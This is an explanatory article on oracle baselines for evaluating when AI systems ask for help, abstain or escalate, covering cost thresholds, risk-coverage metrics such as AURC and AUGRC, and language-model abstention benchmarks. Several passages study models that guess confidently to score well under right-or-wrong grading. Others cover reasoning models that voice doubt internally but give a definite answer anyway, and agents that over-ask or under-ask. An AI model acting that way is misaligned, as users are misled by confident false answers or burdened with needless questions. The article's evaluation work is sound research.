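# Oracle baselines for evaluating when AI systems ask for help

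## What an oracle baseline is and why it is needed

An oracle baseline is a reference policy with access to information that the system under evaluation lacks. Researchers compare a system against one to find out how much better the system's decisions could have been. This comparison is common in work on AI systems that can ask for help. The helper may be a person, an expert program or a stronger model. For each case, the system can act alone, ask the helper, or decline the task, and its help-seeking policy is the rule for choosing among these options. An oracle for that policy might use advance information about which cases the system would get wrong, and ask for help only in those cases.

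Papers often use words such as "abstain", "defer" and "escalate" interchangeably to mean not acting alone. In their narrower senses, abstaining means giving no answer, deferring means handing the decision to the helper, and escalating means handing over in the middle of a task or workflow.

A help-seeking policy can ask too little or too much. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispatcher who asks an AI agent to plan the day's delivery routes but doesn't mention that one driver must return by 10:00. The agent under-asks if it acts alone when help would have been worth the trouble of asking. It may then put that driver on a long route, making the plan impossible to carry out. The agent over-asks if it checks every driver, vehicle and address with the dispatcher before planning. It will probably learn about the 10:00 return, but the dispatcher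 will have spent the morning on questions that mostly made no difference.

Declining to answer makes sense when a helper would do no better than the AI system. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the company's research on false answers, points out that some real-world questions are unanswerable whatever the size of the model. Passing one of those questions to a person would not get it answered.

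Accuracy alone cannot score a system's decisions about when to ask for help. If accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right by itself, with requests and abstentions counted as misses, then the system should never ask. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine two language models that are alike except that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses. The guesser scores higher because some of its guesses are right, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, makes the same argument.

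Suppose instead that accuracy covers only the cases that the system handles itself. Then the best strategy is to handle almost nothing, since a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. The usual remedy is to report both coverage, the share of cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines both formally. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that can abstain, calls a classifier inadequate for practical use if it has nearly full coverage but many errors, or few errors but hardly any coverage. But the two numbers don't determine which of two systems is better when one has higher coverage and the other has lower selective risk.

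The rate of asking is no better as a score, because it doesn't show which cases prompted the questions. Tang and colleagues tested this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. Many of the facts that change the best plan are paired with a fact of the same form about another object that doesn't change it. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Much of their asking was close to indiscriminate, which a count of questions would not have shown.

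### The cost rule

To trade the two errors off against each other, somebody has to put a price on them. Let $c_w$ be the cost of a wrong action and $c_l$ the cost of a request. Assume that a correct action costs nothing and that the helper is always right. If the system's probability of being right is $p$, then acting alone costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average, and asking costs $c_l$ for certain. Asking is the cheaper choice when $c_l < (1-p)c_w$, which rearranges to

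$$p < 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule in this form for language models (the *l* stands for labour). The threshold depends only on the ratio of the error cost to the request cost. If an error costs twice as much as a request, the system should ask whenever it is more likely wrong than right. At a ratio of 4, it should ask when its probability of being right is below 0.75. The threshold rises to 0.9 at a ratio of 10 and 0.98 at 50. If a request costs at least as much as an error, asking is never the better choice. If the system can also decline, it should choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected cost.

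The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, where bad printing or noise in the device can make a character ambiguous. He assigned weights to the consequences of the machine's decisions and minimised the expected loss or, alternatively, the error rate at a given rejection rate. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gives a general relation between the two rates. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, credit Chow with the optimal criterion, which is to reject whenever the probability of the likeliest class falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. Machine learning has called this the reject option ever since. If an error costs 1 and a rejection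 costs $c$, the threshold is $1-c$, which is the cost rule above.

The same rule is present, slightly disguised, in the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, with the threshold $t$ stated in the question. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" gives up 1 point and a wrong answer gives up $1 + t/(1-t) = 1/(1-t)$. The ratio of these two losses is $1-t$, so answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. (At $t = 0.75$ the formula gives a penalty of 3. The 2025 paper prints 2, which looks like a slip.)

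The weak point of this approach is that it needs a common scale for errors and rejections. Franc and colleagues note that the two may come in different physical units, and it is hard to say how many minutes of a person's time equal one injury. They prove that two other formulations, which need no common scale, lead to the same kind of strategy. One caps the selective risk and maximises coverage, and the other fixes the coverage and minimises selective risk. In both, the optimal system acts where its expected loss is below some cutoff and abstains above it. Someone still has to make a value judgement when choosing the cap or the coverage.

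The penalty for asking can also vary. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is available only intermittently and answers one question at a time. An agent can also search old records for the missing detail or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. In this setting one agent's question delays another's, and they prove that no policy that treats each task separately can be optimal. An agent with other work to do may even do better by asking early, because the answer can arrive while it works. The simple rule also fails when the helper makes mistakes, as radiologists do in breast screening.

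### A hundred tasks

An example shows how an evaluator might use the rule and how much the score depends on the choice of oracle. A system faces 100 tasks, and its probability of being right is 0.95 on 60 of them and 0.5 on the other 40. The penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a request, so the threshold is 0.75.

Three trivial baselines need no judgement: always act, always ask, and ask at random. Always acting produces an average of 3 errors on the easy tasks and 20 on the hard ones, for a cost of 92. Always asking costs 100. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy given the true probabilities but not the outcomes. It acts on the 60 easy tasks and asks on the 40 hard ones, for a cost of 12 + 40 = 52. The hindsight oracle is also given the outcomes, so it asks only on the tasks the system would get wrong. There are 23 of these on average, for a cost of 23.

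| Policy | Requests | Errors | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 23 | 92 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ask at random on 40 tasks | 40 | 13.8 | 95.2 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 40 | 3 | 52 |
| Hindsight oracle | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The random policy and the Bayes-optimal policy ask equally often, but the random policy has almost twice the cost. Accuracy is also misleading. Without help, the always-acting system gets 77 tasks right and the Bayes-optimal policy only 57, so a leaderboard that counts right answers would rank the worse policy first. If the score is instead 100 minus the cost in the table, then under the penalty of 3 the always-acting system scores 8, the Bayes-optimal policy scores 48, and a system that never answers scores 0.

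A help-seeking policy that costs 60 saves 32 compared with always acting. The hindsight oracle saves 69, so the policy achieves 46% of the oracle's saving. The Bayes-optimal policy saves 40, and the help-seeking policy achieves 80% of that. The first comparison suggests that the system gets less than half of the available benefit, while the second suggests that it is nearly as good as it can be.

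The two comparisons treat different losses as avoidable. Regret is how much worse a policy does than its reference policy on the same cases. The regret is 37 against the hindsight oracle and 8 against the Bayes-optimal policy. The difference of 29, or 78% of the regret against hindsight, comes from not knowing the future, and no policy that must decide before the outcome can avoid it.

On a task with probability $p$, the Bayes-optimal policy has an expected loss equal to the smaller of $c_l$ and $(1-p)c_w$, while the hindsight oracle's expected loss is $(1-p)c_l$. The unavoidable part is the difference between them, which is the smaller of $p\,c_l$ and $(1-p)(c_w - c_l)$. This is 0.15 on each easy task and 0.5 on each hard one, for a total of 9 + 20 = 29. The difference is zero only when $p$ is 0 or 1, and it is largest at the threshold. A benchmark full of borderline cases will therefore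 make any system look bad against a hindsight oracle, however well it decides when to ask.

The starting point of the scale also matters, though less. If the scale starts at the cost of always asking, the policy that costs 60 closes 52% of the gap to the hindsight oracle. The lowest-cost trivial baseline is the fairest zero point, because a policy shouldn't get credit for beating a worse baseline.

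A total penalty of 60 also doesn't show whether a system asks too little or too much. An under-asking system could reach it by asking on 32 of the 40 hard tasks and acting alone on the other 8, which leads to 7 errors on average. An over-asking system could reach it by asking on all 40 hard tasks and 10 easy ones, which leads to 2.5 errors on average. If the penalty of 4 per error understates the harm an error does, the second system is much safer than the first, even though both have the same regret.

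Regret also doesn't measure how good the system is at the tasks. If better training raised its probability of success on the hard tasks from 0.5 to 0.8, the Bayes-optimal policy would be to always act and never ask. A system that did this would have zero regret and a loss of 44.

The Bayes-optimal policy therefore looks like the better reference, but it is harder to obtain. A hindsight oracle needs only an answer key, while the Bayes-optimal policy needs true probabilities, which are rarely available outside a simulation. Wang and colleagues have them because they wrote the model that generates their tasks. Their optimal policy may use only what it has observed so far. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, their own method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimal policy's. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use real records of human decisions, such as loan approvals, and replace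 the true probability with measured accuracy on each group of similar cases. They then count how often a language model makes the choice that the cost rule prescribes, at the same cost ratio of 4.

Tang and colleagues avoid probabilities by using a form of regret that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. For each hidden fact, a solver finds the plan that minimizes the worst-case loss from not knowing whether the fact holds. That loss is the regret of not asking. In one task, the agent plans a blend of candy. The best possible profit is $2,800 at today's glucose syrup price and would have been $3,250 at the price in the records. But the best blend is the same at either price, so asking about glucose syrup could not recover the $450 difference, and the regret of not asking is zero if the other facts are known. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing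 it can cost about 9% of the attainable profit.

Many published scores have the same form as the 46% above. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants ask about a user's standing preferences before a later task depends on them. Its oracle is given the relevant preference. The oracle gap, the difference between the oracle's score and a model's, was between 62.1 and 76.6 percentage points for eight models by default, and prompting them to ask recovered at most 15.5% of it. That is a poor result, but it is hard to say how much a perfect asker would have recovered. The assistant cannot foresee which preferences will matter, and for 28% of them no earlier session touched on the relevant kind of action, so it had no natural occasion to ask.

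Even with the right threshold, a system can apply it only to its own estimate of $p$. This is where calibration comes in, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If the system in the example rates its chances on the hard tasks at 0.8, it acts on everything and pays 92. If it rates its chances on the easy tasks at 0.7, it asks about everything and pays 100. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as shifting the threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. (They also find that language models behave as if they had very different thresholds to begin with.)

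Small errors in estimated probabilities do harm near the rejection threshold but are often harmless elsewhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the rejection cost is 0.2, the decision is the same whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class.

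### What the reference has that the system lacks

Five kinds of oracle baseline recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in the information they use. The first uses the actual outcomes. Examples are the hindsight oracle and the perfect ordering in Rabanser and Papernot's *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. The second, such as the Bayes-optimal policy, uses only the true probabilities. The third is trained on the test conditions. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues do this in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025) to obtain a near-optimal reference, which they state is "not a valid solution" to their problem. In the fourth, the evaluator supplies all the missing information at the start. When Tang and colleagues gave their four models every hidden fact, the share of first plans that nobody could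 carry out dropped from 58–98% to 5–28%. The fifth is the helper's own performance on the same cases, which a good policy can beat if the helper also makes mistakes.

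## Classifiers compared with a perfect ranking of their own errors

The perfect ordering mentioned above is the standard oracle for selective classifiers, which are classifiers that can abstain. A selective classifier consists of a classifier $h$, which assigns a class to each input $x$, and a score $g$, which gives the confidence in that answer. The system returns $h(x)$ if $g(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$, and abstains otherwise. A common score is softmax confidence, the largest class probability that a neural network outputs. This setting has no helper, and abstaining carries no penalty.

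Different users will want different thresholds, so researchers usually evaluate all of them at once. They run the classifier on labelled test cases, sort the answers from most to least confident, and accept them one at a time. After each step they record the coverage and the selective risk. Plotted against each other, these numbers give the risk-coverage curve. Here is a made-up example with five answers, of which three are right:

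| Coverage | Answer just accepted | Selective risk | Selective risk under perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | right | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | right | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | wrong | 33% | 0% |
| 80% | right | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | wrong | 40% | 40% |

The last column shows the oracle, which accepts all three right answers before either wrong one. Both columns end at 40%, because at full coverage the order makes no difference.

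### The oracle curve and the area under it

The oracle can't change the classifier's answers. If the accuracy at full coverage is $a$, then a fraction $a$ of the cases have right answers, and the best possible order puts all of those first. The oracle's accuracy at coverage $c$ is therefore

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\[2pt] a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

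If a classifier's accuracy is 0.71, the oracle makes no errors up to 71% coverage. At 90% coverage it has to include some wrong answers, and its accuracy is 0.71/0.9, or 0.79. A system that reaches 0.75 at that coverage is only 4 points below the best possible ordering.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, reduce the comparison to a single number. They average the selective risk over all coverage levels to get the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), then subtract the AURC of the best ordering in hindsight. The difference, called the excess AURC, is zero for a perfect ordering. In the table above, the classifier's AURC is 0.197 and the oracle's is 0.130, so the excess is 0.067.

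For a large test set with error rate $r$, the oracle's area is approximately $r+(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. For example, a network that sorts CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 categories has an error rate of about 29% on 10,000 test images, and the oracle's area is about 0.048. (The formula gives 0.047 for exactly 29%, so the 29% is evidently rounded.) When the network rejects the less confident half of the images, its error rate falls to about 6%, whereas the oracle's would be zero.

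Excess AURC still depends heavily on accuracy, although Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure they could compare across problems. A random ordering has risk $r$ at every coverage, so its AURC is $r$. Subtracting the oracle's area leaves an excess of $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. That is 0.243 at an accuracy of 71% and only 0.049 at 95%. An excess of 0.04 would therefore be a good result for the weaker classifier, but it would mean that the stronger classifier's confidence was hardly better than chance.

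A normalised version divides the excess by the excess of a random ordering, so 0 means perfect and 1 means random. The five answers above have an excess of 0.067, compared with 0.27 for a random ordering, so their normalised score is 0.25.

### Confident errors and AUGRC

The more serious objection to AURC is that it gives the most weight to the most confident errors. Such an error enters the selective risk when the system has accepted very few cases, so it raises the risk steeply, and it stays in the average at every later step. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact weights. If a fraction $G$ of all cases have lower confidence than a given error, the error's weight in AURC is $-\ln(1-G)$. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the confidence order and 4.6 for one at the edge of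 the most confident 1%. In a test set of 10,000 cases, an error on the single most confident case has a weight of about 9.8, as much as fourteen errors in the middle.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that this can reverse a comparison. They compared two methods of estimating confidence on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten categories. One method had higher accuracy and better AUROC but worse AURC, because of a few highly confident errors out of 446 in all. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so part of the AURC penalty came from problems with the labels.

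Their replacement averages a different quantity, the share of *all* cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. Selective risk divides the errors by the number of accepted cases, and this generalised risk divides them by the total. The area under the resulting curve is AUGRC. An error's weight is now simply $G$, so the most confident error counts about twice as much as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues derive the formula

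$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is answered wrongly and with higher confidence than the second. Part of this probability comes from wrong answers ranked above correct ones, and a perfect ordering removes that part. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.8 has an AUGRC of 0.083, of which 0.041 comes from imperfect ordering. At the same accuracy, AUGRC would be 0.042 with the oracle's perfect ordering and 0.145 with random confidence.

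The choice between the two measures can change which confidence scores rank highest. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six data sets by each measure, and the top three differed on five of the six. AURC is still used, however. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports it together with the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage.

AUGRC cannot rank two confidence scores for the same classifier differently from AUROC, because the share of the distance between random and perfect ordering that a score closes is $2\times\mathrm{AUROC}-1$ at any accuracy. For the system in the example, that share is 60%. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirms the formula on its own runs and therefore does not count AUGRC as independent evidence. It also found a case where the whole curve favored one score and a fixed operating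 point favored the other by 8.2 percentage points, although the data couldn't settle which score was better. A hospital that will run a system at only one threshold should care more about the risk at that threshold than about an average over thresholds it will never use.

I think AURC's weighting is reasonable for some purposes. For example, someone who plans to accept only the most confident 5% of answers has good reason to worry about errors among them.

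Both measures normally count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a mistake in a practice algebra problem with a wrong medication dose. Two systems with errors at the same places in the order have the same AURC, even if all of one system's errors are wrong doses. The paper instead gives each question its own penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. A right answer scores 1, and refusing an answerable question scores −2 in the main setting. Answering is then worthwhile if the probability of being right is at least $(L-2)/(L+1)$. This threshold is 0.5 when $L = 5$ and 0.86 when $L = 20$, so sorting by confidence alone no longer gives the best order.

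### Where the gap comes from

An area shows how far a classifier is from the oracle but not why. Rabanser and Papernot study the gap at each coverage level, which they define as the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's accuracy on the cases it accepts. The average of this gap over all coverage levels is the excess AURC. They bound it by a sum of five terms:

$$\text{gap}\le\text{label noise}+\text{model limits}+\text{ranking error}+\text{sampling noise}+\text{remainder}.$$

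| Term | What it measures | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases | repeated labelling, losses that tolerate noise |
| Model limits | how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on those cases | larger models, pre-training |
| Ranking error | accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases | ensembles, scores that use the network's internal features |
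| Sampling noise | chance variation in a finite test set | more validation data |
| Remainder | imperfect training and distribution shift | adaptation to the new data |

The ranking term is the classifier's average true probability of being right over the fraction $c$ of cases where that probability is highest, minus the average over the cases the system actually accepts. The sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

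The definition of the model-limits term seems to contain a slip. As printed, it compares the classifier's probability of being right with the probability that the label is 1, so the term can be large when the classifier correctly answers 0. The verbal description fits only if the definition instead compares the classifier's probability of being right with the best achievable probability of being right.

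The sum is also an upper bound, so its terms are not shares of the gap. At full coverage, the gap is zero for every classifier because all tasks are included and their order doesn't matter, but the noise term doesn't vanish. For the 100 tasks in the earlier example, it would be 0.23 even if no classifier could do better on them.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the sources one at a time. On artificial data shaped like two interlocking crescents, the curve fell further below the oracle's as they increased the overlap between the crescents. A simple linear model left a larger gap than a small neural network. On photographs, larger networks came closer to the oracle than smaller ones. To test distribution shift, they blurred, darkened and otherwise corrupted images with increasing severity, and ran a cancer detector on tissue slides from a different hospital system. The gap widened as the shift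 grew, so abstention became less reliable on unfamiliar data, where a user would need it most.

They also ran a preliminary test on two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, answering multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Share of random excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
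| ARC-Challenge | 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude from the excess AURC that greater capacity reduces the gap, which is true of the gap as they define it. But the last column, which divides each figure by $-a\ln a$, shows no improvement in ordering. The larger model answered more questions correctly but was no better at identifying which of its answers were wrong.

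Their test of label noise has a similar problem. They divided the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the 4B model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. An excess of 0.316 is bad at any accuracy, since random ordering never produces more than 0.368. The 0.018 is harder to interpret, because random ordering would produce an excess of only 0.020 if the model got 98% of the easiest questions right. A small excess there need not mean that the model's confidence was informative. Disagreement between people and models may also reflect difficulty, not just faulty or ambiguous questions.

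### Why rescaling confidence hardly helps

Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier after training by passing its scores through a function fitted on held-out data. If the function is strictly increasing, the order of the cases stays the same. At any given coverage the system then accepts exactly the same cases as before, so the curve and the gap don't move. Histogram binning, which replaces all scores in a range with a single value, can even do harm, because it creates ties and throws away the order within each range. (*ShiftGuard* scores ties by the risk expected when their order is random, so that a lucky sequence in the data file can't improve the result.)

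The most common correction, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. The predicted class stays the same, but with three or more classes the order of two inputs by confidence can change. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one image and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At $T=1$ the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system accepts the first image before the second. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. This happens because a higher temperature gives more weight to classes well behind the top one. The first image has two classes moderately behind the top one, while the second has only one close behind. With two classes, the order can't change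 because there is only one other class.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are rare because two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures. I don't find this convincing as it stands, because a swap requires only that the crossing lie between 1 and the fitted temperature, and how often that happens depends on the data. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 classifiers on the ImageNet photographs, found that temperature scaling considerably improved the weaker models and brought them closer to the best. The models whose AUROC improved were not always the ones whose calibration improved. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged.

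Reordering the predictions has a larger effect. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, whose disagreements carry information that one network's confidence lacks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser's thesis, compares an ensemble with plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-100. Training was stopped early where necessary to give every method the same full-coverage accuracy of 77%, so the differences below come from ordering alone. The oracle column is calculated from the formula for the oracle curve.

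| Coverage | Softmax confidence | Deep ensemble | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 98.1% | 99.2% | 100% |

At 80% coverage the ensemble removes about a fifth of the gap of 13 points.

How well an uncertainty score predicts errors also depends on what it measures. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied software that identifies molecules from mass spectra by predicting which chemical substructures are present, then ranking candidate molecules by how well they match. Uncertainty about the ranking predicted whether the correct molecule would come first much better than uncertainty about the substructures, which was a poor predictor.

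Calibration still matters for help-seeking, because the risk-coverage curve leaves out the choice of threshold. The overconfident system in the 100-task example, which never asks for help, has the same curve and the same excess AURC as a well-calibrated one.

One way around the problem is to choose the threshold from observed errors. Jürgens and colleagues' procedure takes a tolerable error rate and a set of labelled calibration cases. It computes a statistical upper limit on the selective risk at each possible threshold, then picks the threshold with the greatest coverage among those whose limit is within the tolerable rate. The true risk then stays within that rate with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so distribution shift can break it.

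### Known probabilities and known outcomes

Rabanser and Papernot describe their oracle as ranking inputs by their true probability of being answered correctly, but the formula for its curve requires a stronger oracle that knows which answers will be correct. In the 100-task example, a ranking by true probability accepts the 60 easy tasks first, so its expected accuracy at 60% coverage is 95%. The formula gives 100% at that coverage because the full-coverage accuracy, 77%, is higher than 60%. To reach 100%, an oracle must know the outcomes so that it can replace the 3 easy tasks that the system will get wrong with hard ones that it will get right.

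The two oracles agree when every probability is either 0 or 1. Rabanser and Papernot state a no-noise assumption beside the formula but leave it out of the proof in their appendix. There they argue that if the average probability of being right is $a$, then at least a fraction $a$ of the cases must have probability 1. The 100-task example contradicts this, since the average is 0.77 and no task has probability 1. In one experiment in the thesis, a score reaches the oracle curve exactly, but the simulation assigns the scores after checking which answers are correct. Geifman and colleagues are clearer on this point because they call their reference optimal "in hindsight".

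A system that knew its exact chance of success on each of the 100 tasks, and ordered them perfectly by those chances, would still have an excess AURC of 0.063. That is 31% of the excess of a random ordering, close to the Gemma models' 35% to 37%. The score therefore can't show whether those models order their answers badly or whether much of their error is unpredictable from anything they have access to.

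Even without noise, the oracle is a very demanding baseline. On a task with two possible answers, matching it is as hard as solving the task, because a system that could tell for certain which of its answers were wrong could switch them and would never need to abstain.

The proof contains a more useful comparison, which splits the gap between a system and the oracle curve exactly into two parts. Suppose that at 60% coverage a system accepts 50 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones. Its expected accuracy is 87.5%, which is 12.5 points below the oracle curve. Even the best ranking by true probability is 5 points below the curve, and no change to the confidence score could recover those 5 points. The other 7.5 points are the ranking error.

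True probabilities are seldom available, but Rabanser and Papernot offer a practical check for ranking error. They train a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features, and compare its predictions with the classifier's own confidence. If the second network does better, the features contain information about errors that isn't reflected in the confidence score. They found little such information on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the second network did much better than softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than the ensemble. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to recognise 196 types of car, its advantage was small only against the ensemble. An advantage shows that some of the gap is avoidable, without requiring a comparison with an oracle that has seen the answers. The ranking may still be imperfect when the second network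 has no advantage, since a better predictor might have one.

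## Language models that may decline or escalate

A language model usually replies without a confidence score, so an evaluator often has no ranking to compare with a perfect one and must instead decide, for each reply, whether the model should have answered. One method is to label every question in advance as answerable or unanswerable. The other is to assign penalties to errors and requests for help, then apply the cost rule. The two methods give different results when a question has a known answer that the model being tested would get wrong. The model should answer according to the label, but ask for help according to the cost rule.

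### Questions with labels

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use labels. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions, many of which have no definite answer. In one example, a dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned. The benchmark has six categories of such questions:

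| Category | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail wouldn't help | unsolved problems, future events |
| False premise | the question assumes something untrue | whether leopards with wings outfly birds |
| Stale | the answer may have changed since training | current affairs |
| Subjective | the answer depends on a point of view | contested moral choices |
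| Underspecified context | the accompanying text lacks a necessary fact | medical cases without the patient's details |
| Underspecified intent | the user's meaning is unclear | questions that don't say which country they concern |

Kirichenko and colleagues produced some of the labels by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, and kept the complete versions as answerable counterparts. For current affairs, they compared two dated versions of a question set and labelled a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed between the two.

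The benchmark counts many kinds of reply as abstention, including "I don't know", a request for clarification, a strong caveat, and a correction of a false premise, such as pointing out that leopards don't have wings. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The oracle, a policy that reads the labels, scores 1 on all three. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because most models had precision close to 1 on most datasets.

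A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each reply is an abstention. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample. However, its prompt includes the correct label, with a warning that the label may be noisy. If the label biases its judgments, it will count too many abstentions on unanswerable questions and too few on answerable ones, which inflates both recall and precision.

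### The effect of reasoning training

The benchmark's best-known result is that reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. The figure comes from two pairs of models:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 0.81 | 0.46 |
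| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The 24% figure is the average of two drops, of 20 and 28 percentage points. In relative terms, the models lost 30% and 39% of their correct abstentions. Both reasoning models also became more accurate.

Other comparisons in the same paper show much smaller effects. Tülu 3 is a series of models with a published checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall only from 0.67 to 0.66 in the larger model and from 0.53 to 0.51 in the smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.66, against 0.69 for GPT-4o. The large drop may therefore be partly due to how those two reasoning models in particular learned to reason.

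Models often express doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it also saw the reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on flawed mathematics problems. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the problems. The researchers then interrupted the reasoning of models that had failed to abstain and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had been repeating the same reasoning, it could then abstain correctly.

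They also asked the interrupted models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence, because the request itself tells the model that the problem is unanswerable. A better test used linear classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most could separate answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. Like Rabanser and Papernot's second network, these classifiers show that some of the failures were avoidable with information already inside the model.

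### Scores from 2026

Later work mostly supports the direction of the 2025 finding. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. The ordinary versions did better overall, an advantage that came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chain and then kept reasoning. Penalising reasoning beyond that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the chains by 44%.

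The same study found that people recognised unanswerable questions better than every reasoning model tested. But the 83 participants chose between two buttons, one labelled "Not definitively answerable". The models had to abstain in free text, without being offered that option, although their prompt warned that information might be missing.

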